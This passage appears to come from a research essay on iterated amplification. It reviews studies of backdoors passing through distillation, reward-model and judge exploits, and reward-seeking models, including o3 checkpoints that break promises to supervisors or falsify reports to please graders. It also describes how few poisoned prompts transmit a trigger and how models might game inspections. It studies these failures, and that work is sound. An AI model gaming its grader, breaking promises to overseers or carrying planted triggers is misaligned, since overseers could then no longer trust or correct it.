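A backdoor is a useful test of the second link because the experimenters know exactly which input triggers it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues distilled each of six existing backdoored language models into a clean model, using a popular set of ordinary instructions. The triggers worked on the teachers between 10% and 93% of the time but on the students less than 6% of the time. The triggers hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so the students had little chance to learn about them. When De Muri and colleagues designed triggers with the likely distillation data in mind, the success rate on students rose to about 60%.

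Whether a student copies its teacher's flaws depends largely on whether it learns only from the teacher's answers or also from the probabilities behind them. Suppose a trigger has left the teacher with a one in 100,000 chance of refusing an ordinary question. A sample of 3,000 answers has only about a 3% chance of containing such a refusal. But a student that learns from the full probabilities receives information about that small chance on every question.

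*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using teachers that refused 99–100% of requests containing a trigger. No distillation example directly taught the triggered behaviour. The table shows how often students refused requests containing a trigger designed to survive distillation.

| Student | Before distillation | Sampled number lists | Full probabilities, number lists | Sampled answers to questions | Full probabilities, questions |
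|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Broad knowledge passed on much more easily than the backdoors did. When a teacher had trained on questions from a science exam, its student trained only on number lists, yet the student's score on other questions from that exam rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. With a teacher that lacked the exam training, the score fell to 47.4%. On a harder exam, the two teachers' students differed by only 1.5 percentage points, and most results come from a single training run. Still, the contrast with the backdoors fits the idea that distillation passes on constant shifts in behavior more readily than flaws that depend on a particular input.

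An amplified overseer usually can't supply full probabilities, because its answer depends on many model calls and on H's choices. It supplies finished answers instead, which transmitted almost none of the backdoors in these experiments. Developers could get probabilities from a model that writes the overseer's final answer, and might want to because probabilities help students learn. However, training on probabilities is also the method that transmits hidden flaws best.

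### When the training data contain the trigger

A student that has its teacher's backdoor may have learned it from the data alone. To separate the teacher's effect from the data's, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained some students without a teacher. Of the 3,000 prompts they used, 150 contained a trigger that made the teachers refuse. The students without a teacher were trained on human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and a fixed refusal to the 150 with the trigger.

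When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The smallest student, Qwen, needed a teacher. It refused triggered prompts about 10% of the time without one, 62% after learning from the teacher's text, and 95% after also learning from the teacher's full probabilities. The refusals in the training text were the same in the first two cases, so the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts must have made the difference. Sumit and colleagues suggest that another model's style is easier for a small model to learn than human writing, which leaves it more capacity for the few triggered examples.

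The flaw was also set off by different prompts in the students than in their teachers. The three Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% of those prompts, but 85–88% when the trigger came at the end, the only place they had seen it in training. Other students responded more than their teachers to strings that weren't the trigger. When the trigger appeared at random positions, the Gemma teachers refused 14% of prompts containing some other meaningless string, and their students refused 26%.

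When no training prompt contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues found no measurable transfer in any model family, even with full probabilities. But they counted only refusals that began with the exact sentence the teacher had learned, so they may have missed some transfer. Mansurov and colleagues also looked for the exact sentence at first and found 0% transfer everywhere. A language-model judge later scored some of the same students as refusing 85.5% of the time, because they worded their refusals differently.

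A fairly small number of examples can pass on a flaw. In the Qwen experiments, 60 triggered prompts in 3,000 were too few to pass on the backdoor, but 150 were enough. An attacker might therefore need to slip adversarial leases into only a small share of A1's training questions, provided that the overseer misjudges those leases.

Some older reports of backdoors surviving distillation may describe weaknesses that the models would have shared anyway. *BackWeak* (2025) found that many triggers in earlier distillation studies act more like strong adversarial alterations than planted triggers, so they could fool a student that had inherited no backdoor from its teacher. But *BackWeak* also reports that backdoors with much weaker triggers reliably pass from teacher to student.

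### What a fresh network leaves behind

Starting a student from random parameters can prevent it from acquiring a skill its teacher has been trained to suppress. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied models that had learned an unwanted skill. In one experiment, they aimed to remove Korean from a small model trained on both English and Korean. They also trained a clean model on English only, then taught two students to match its outputs. One student started from random parameters and the other from the bilingual model's parameters.

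The students ended up with almost the same outputs, but they responded differently to 500 steps of training on Korean. The one that started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random parameters learned about as slowly as the clean model. The bilingual model's parameters had kept traces of Korean that didn't show in the outputs. Similarly, models quickly relearned a skill that existing methods had suppressed, but relearned it much more slowly if Lee and colleagues distilled them into a network with random parameters after the suppression.

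This suggests that in iterated amplification, a new network would lose flaws that depend on what earlier training left in the old parameters. It would be less likely to lose a flaw that affects the overseer's answers to training questions, or one that any network tends to develop from the same data. In the Go experiments, the ring flaw came back soon after a new, randomly initialized network started learning from the old one's games.

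Training each generation from nothing would be expensive. Lee and colleagues tested a compromise that mixes the old parameters with random noise:

new start = (1 − α) · old parameters + α · β · noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 makes the student start from completely random weights. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. Developers could probably use a similar method between rounds of amplification, though Lee and colleagues tested resistance to relearning, not to a search for adversarial inputs.

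### Passing on robustness

The optimistic case depends on distillation passing on the overseer's security as well as its answers. Experiments with image classifiers suggest that ordinary distillation does this poorly. According to *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), a student that learns from an ordinary teacher isn't robust, while one that learns from an adversarially trained teacher is more robust than an ordinary network. Adding adversarial images to distillation made the student more robust still, and its decision boundary closely followed the teacher's.

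*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also found that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. Two models can agree on every training image but react differently when someone alters one. If the student's confidence falls five times as fast as the teacher's when the image changes, an attacker can fool the student with about a fifth of the alteration. The paper proposes training the student to match the teacher's input gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the image. Under certain assumptions, a student trained this way is provably at least as robust as the teacher.

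This would be hard to apply to an amplified overseer, which has no simple gradient because a person chooses the subquestions. Developers could instead give the overseer adversarial inputs and train A1 on its answers, though each input would require many slow calls.

A more robust teacher often fails to make its student more robust, and sometimes does harm. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes this to training images that are too hard for the student to classify robustly. If the teacher gives confident answers on those images, the student memorises accidental details to match them, and these details eventually overwhelm the robust patterns it has learned. A teacher that is uncertain about the same images avoids this. An overseer might cause a similar problem if it reaches confident answers through thousands of steps that A1 can't reproduce in a single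 step.

Language models can also learn from improved versions of their own answers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) alternates between collecting successful attacks on a model and training the model to resist them. For a Qwen model, the number of successful attacks collected fell from 5,784, covering 99 harmful behaviours, to 11, covering nine. This is a large improvement against the attack methods used in the loop. But it was measured on the training set, and in Go a newly trained adversary usually found a weakness that the repairs had missed.

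### More than one generation

Vo and colleagues followed a hidden trait through ten rounds of distillation. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it continue number lists, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists and used that copy to produce the lists for the next one. In three such series, the owl-trained model mentioned owls in every test answer. On average, its first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

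If every round had matched the first, the rate would have been about 0.3% by the tenth generation. The first round was unusual because it replaced text about owls with numbers. After that, the rate fell by about 14% per generation between the first and fifth generations and by about 7% per generation between the fifth and tenth, so s in the bookkeeping model rose towards 1. Ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

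Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation kept about 57% of the shift. Without the usual system prompt, these models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but part of the shift remained. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test run in the wrong context could therefore miss an inherited trait.

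These series probably overstate how well a typical trait survives. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and a series with too few usable lists failed to transmit the trait at all. The series also tested a preference for owls rather than a vulnerability, and all the models shared a base.

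*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* tested openly expressed traits instead of hidden ones. When each generation started again from the original model, traits such as superstitious optimism mostly faded or stayed at the same level, in some cases for at least 20 rounds. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in training. In one set-up, the trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. When the models generated free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and strong growth usually made the text less coherent.

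Traits grew much more reliably when each generation started from the previous model's parameters and learned to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. In some runs the trait became extreme. Growth mostly disappeared when each generation started from the original model instead. Christiano and colleagues also kept training the same network in 2018, but it learned by imitation, without a comparison that rewarded moving further from the original. None of the later series had an amplified overseer between generations that might have noticed and corrected the trait.

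## Whether training against the overseer seeks out its flaws

In most distillation experiments, the student imitates its teacher, but Christiano's plan also uses reinforcement learning on the overseer's scores. An imitator mainly picks up mistakes its overseer makes in ordinary work, but training on approval pushes a model towards anything the overseer wrongly approves of, including answers the overseer would almost never write itself.

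### Copying answers and searching for approval

Suppose H approves almost any report on a lease that cites a court ruling, and that the overseer's own reports cite an invented ruling one time in a million. A perfect imitator of the overseer will cite invented rulings at the same rate. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes many reports, and the rare ones with an invented ruling get undeserved high scores. Each update then makes such reports a little more common, which can happen without any understanding of why the trick works.

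A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from an imitation of the overseer. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answer probabilities differ from the imitator's. If training finds the best compromise between score and penalty, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(its probability under imitation) × e^(score / β)

Scoring Δ points above the rest therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e^(Δ/β). The table shows how likely the one-in-a-million trick becomes if it scores 10 points more than every other answer.

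| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Cutting β to a quarter of its value makes a very rare trick nearly universal. Developers can't calculate a safe β in advance, because they don't know that the trick exists or how well it scores.

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough, but a short run may never reach that point, because training can't reinforce an answer that never occurs. If the model writes 100,000 reports in training, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them contains the invented ruling. With 10 million reports, at least one almost certainly will.

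### A simple search with a lot of computing power

Wei Dai worried about longer training runs. He objected to Hubinger that even an unintelligent training process might find every attack on the overseer if it had enough computation.

Besides inspecting successive versions, Hubinger relied on the overseer knowing everything the model knows, which should defeat attacks that depend on knowledge the overseer lacks. He expected the most dangerous attacks to come from the model rather than the training process. Dai replied that excluding one class of attacks doesn't help much, since making a strong argument would require listing every class and showing how the overseer catches each. Hubinger agreed, and hoped that approving only transparent models would cover every class once researchers better understood what transparent optimisation looks like.

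In a separate discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested keeping the trained model close to an imitation of the overseer. The KL penalty is one way to do this. Another is a quantilizer, which takes the answers an imitator might give, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them, and picks one at random. No answer can be more than 1/q times as likely as under imitation. With q at 1%, the invented ruling appears in at most one report in 10,000, however highly H rates it. But a quantilizer also misses the very best plans, which an ordinary reinforcement learner could find. Dai asked how cautious the setting would have to be and how anyone would analyse the trade-off.

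Christiano called these solutions "tricky but maybe helpful". He was more concerned that developers have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. A competitive system must be able to consider many actions and choose the one with the highest estimated value, and this search can find errors in the estimate even if the system learned purely by imitation. Amplification also multiplies the optimisation each person or copy already does. He mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification.

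Dai thought the two searches differed in an important way because an overseer searching for a good action knows the particular situation. It can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw in the evaluation, whereas training searches by rules that the designers fixed beforehand for every situation. The number of candidates also matters. If one flat listing in a million contains a trick that fools the evaluation, a search over 40 listings has a 0.004% chance of including one, while a training run with 10 million answers would include about ten equally rare tricks. So Christiano seems right that the flaw remains without reinforcement learning, but there may be far fewer chances to hit it.

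Dai had already assumed that the overseer would use meta-execution and was worried about the flaws it might add. Splitting a task into subtasks resembles programming, and programmers make mistakes. Security amplification isn't designed to remove these mistakes, and training on approval would reward any answer that gained approval because of them.

### Inspection as a constraint

Hubinger also proposed that passing inspection could be a requirement, rather than a penalty that training weighs against good performance, so a model couldn't make up for failing by giving better answers. Dai asked what would then supply the reward, and it turned out that the two had different schemes in mind.

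In Hubinger's scheme, the model learns its answers by imitating the overseer, so training never rewards it for finding answers that the overseer overrates. Only the inspection creates that pressure. Dai was much more optimistic about this version, but understood that Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers too. Ought had moved from splitting up the task of answering a question to splitting up the task of evaluating an answer, and an overseer that evaluates answers naturally produces scores. An evaluator can have many different flaws, and a constraint on inspection leaves all of them exploitable.

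Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he disagreed with Christiano on this because he was more sceptical of leaving the supervised setting. He still thought a constraint would help if developers did leave it. A high score shows that the overseer likes the answers, but the model may be tricking it, and inspecting the model's internals separately could rule that out.

However, he didn't favour the constraint in practice. He expected transparency to be difficult enough that training should push the model towards it continuously. He also expected that many models with objectives of their own would benefit from gaming the inspection, even if training never rewarded it. He wanted a model that wouldn't try to game the inspection because it was corrigible or "myopic" (roughly, not planning beyond its immediate task).

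### FAR.AI's comparison of schemes

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* generalises this concern. It divides each training scheme into a main system, which people will eventually use, and a helper model that trains or checks it. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. The table gives the organisation's subjective ratings.

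| Scheme | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to attack the helper depends on how much computation it can spend on the attack and how much information it has about the helper. Its incentive to attack is high when training maximises the helper's verdict. In iterated amplification by imitation, the copies have a lot of information about their own weaknesses, so their ability is high, but their incentive is low because they do better by avoiding those weaknesses.

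Christiano's full plan doesn't fit the row for imitation, since it is meant to rely mainly on the overseer's scores to ensure good behaviour. By FAR.AI's reasoning, a version trained on approval would have both a high ability and a high incentive, a combination found in no scheme in the table. Iterated amplification stays at medium risk because of its low incentive, which comes from the choice of imitation rather than from amplification.

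FAR.AI considers flaws in the helper more worrying than flaws in the main system, because the helper's flaws affect the main system's alignment. In iterated amplification, the main system becomes the next helper, so this distinction disappears after one round.

The incentive to exploit auditing tools is rated medium, even though these tools supply no training signal. If developers abandon a run or change its settings whenever a model fails an audit, they are selecting for models that pass. If an audit misses 10% of bad models and every run produces a bad one, the chance that at least one passes in ten runs is about 65%. Hubinger's hard constraint on inspection would face the same pressure if developers kept retraining until a model met it.

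### Graders that approve of nonsense

Over-optimisation has been a familiar problem since developers began training language models on learned reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Answers improve at first, but later the predicted rating keeps rising while people's actual ratings fall, because the language model has started to exploit errors in the predictions. Developers usually guard against this by stopping training early or penalising the model for diverging from its starting version.

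A search can still find large errors in newer reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2. They let the search leave ordinary language, and it found meaningless strings. In the two versions of the experiment, these strings averaged 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5. The gibberish outscored the matching GPT-5 answer 97.6% of the time in one version and every time in the other.

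The search used only the scores, which any model trained against a grader also receives. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately steered it away from normal text. A student that began by imitating a sensible overseer would start out producing normal text, and a KL penalty would tend to keep it there. The experiment is therefore better evidence that high-scoring nonsense exists than that ordinary training would reach it. It also shows that Δ, the nonsense's score advantage over a good answer, can be 16 to 26 points, which would overwhelm a weak penalty even if the gibberish were very improbable at the start.

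Some graders are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them closer to an amplified overseer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such graders could approve answers with almost no content. It describes related work in which graders of mathematical reasoning accepted empty symbols or nonsense as correct. The weaknesses persisted when the grader reasoned step by step or took a majority vote over several judgements, which are simple ways of amplifying it. Adding suitable examples to the grader's training data reduced the problem significantly. Similar training also improved the Go programs against known attacks, but new adversaries then found other attacks that worked.

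H would presumably reject gibberish on sight, but in a large overseer, copies of the model do most of the grading, and H may see only their verdicts. The surviving exploits would then be those that fool the copies and never reach H, and subtler ones, such as the invented ruling, that fool both the copies and H.

### Whether models learn to seek approval itself

A model could learn many separate tricks that happen to please its grader, or it could learn the general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it. The general strategy would be worse for the optimists' case, since the model could then exploit an error it had never been rewarded for exploiting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this strategy, which is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves identically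 to one that tries to help its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

They therefore changed what the model believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set implied that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. The other set reversed this. The documents described only what each party rewarded, never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate a character in them. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure of grader-following is

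log-odds of R (grader prefers double) − log-odds of R (grader prefers single)

A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. The documents had to describe two parties with opposite preferences, because when they described only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't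 involve the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations but small and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
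|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what graders reward multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. When the late version believed that graders reward results, it broke its promise 87% of the time, which is close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Most of the effect in the late version therefore came from the belief that graders reward honesty. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

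Deliberately training models to cheat had a similar effect. Researchers outside the team had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to cheat on tests for a higher reward. On one coding-style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

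These results bear on Hubinger's assumption that training finds exploits slowly enough for an earlier overseer to notice. The late o3 changed its behaviour after learning a fact about the grader, without being rewarded for the new behaviour. If a model trained on approval learned from a document that H defers to court rulings, it might start inventing rulings at once, leaving no intermediate versions for an overseer to inspect.

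The main evidence comes from one training run, though. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model follow its grader. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. Safety training might not help, since a model that correctly guesses what the safety grader rewards will score well without changing its strategy.

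### Why a trait spreads without being rewarded

A flaw can become more common in reinforcement learning even if it doesn't raise the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for changes in a population. In its simplest form, with z equal to 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the others, and w the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability, it is

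change in the trait's share = covariance of w and z / average of w

Suppose 10% of reports cite a ruling, and each update multiplies the probability of those reports by 1.2 relative to the others. Their share rises to 11.8% after one update, about 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. The equation contains only a covariance, so the ruling needn't be the reason for the higher score. Careful reports might score well because they are careful and also happen to cite more rulings, in which case citing rulings would spread along with the care.

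Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured. Developers might be able to use such estimates to notice a bad trait while it is still rare, but only if they think to measure it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers quantitatively compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

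One such argument is that varied training favours general habits over special tricks. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread equally over ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a habit of asking what the grader wants can get all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick gets only ten updates and the habit can still get 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy mathematical model to show that enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. In the model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of this reasoning multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

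Iterated amplification would probably be varied training of this kind. The overseer is meant to handle almost any question, and splitting questions produces many more kinds of subquestion, but the same overseer judges them all. Variety usually helps a model generalise, and here it could also help the model learn about its overseer.

### Whether an exploit weakens the next overseer

An exploit learned in one round could affect the next overseer in two ways. First, if A1 has learned that citing rulings wins approval, its copies will cite them in their reports to H, who is now deciding how to score A2. H then faces the trick in everyday work, without any outside attacker. Second, A1 was also trained to judge other models' answers, and it earned approval for verdicts that the old overseer agreed with. If that overseer fell for invented rulings, A1 has learned to accept them too.

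Limiting how far the model moves in each round doesn't necessarily limit how far it moves in total. With β at 2, training multiplied the odds of the one-in-a-million trick by only 148. If the next overseer uses the trick as often as A1 does, and the next round stays equally close to an imitation of that overseer, the share of answers with the trick grows as follows.

| Round | Share of answers that use the trick |
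|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |

A quantilizer has the same difficulty. It guarantees at most a hundredfold increase per round, but three rounds allow a millionfold increase, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Developers could avoid this by measuring every model's distance from the original human instead of from the latest overseer, but the models would then have little room to become more capable. The other way to stop the growth is for the overseer to remove tricks between rounds. The share would fall if it removed more than 147 of every 148.

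The evidence is indirect. Researchers repeatedly trained models to prefer the previous generation's answers to the original model's. Traits such as sycophancy often grew, but they mostly stopped growing when each generation's training started from the original model. These results fit the arithmetic, although the training signal included the trait and no overseer tried to catch it.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a loop in which the grader changes along with the model. A small Qwen model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The rating was the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model. In some runs, the model ended up claiming human-like feelings or writing strings of hyphenated words, and in one it learned to announce that its answer was a complete draft worth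 "a full Band 10/10".

Training didn't directly reward the model for giving higher ratings, so the last result is a small example of a model learning to write what it rates highly. It doesn't establish that the model's judgement got worse. The untrained model already tended to rate itself highly, giving a nine in 42 of the 71 replies in which it named a single number. The model also had no criteria for its ratings, so there was no correct rating to compare them with. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project.

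An exploit might also make the next overseer's job easier, because a model that deliberately plays to its grader has to represent what the grader rewards, and an inspector may be able to find that representation. In Højmark and colleagues' evaluations for reward-seeking, early and late versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal much of the behaviour but probably not all of it. If A1 cited an invented ruling out of habit, without thinking of H, it would leave no such evidence.

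A direct test would start with an overseer that has a planted weakness. The experimenters would train one model to imitate this overseer and another to win its approval, build a new overseer from each model, and measure how often each one misses the weakness. They would also need a third overseer, built from the original model, to show whether either kind of training had increased that rate.
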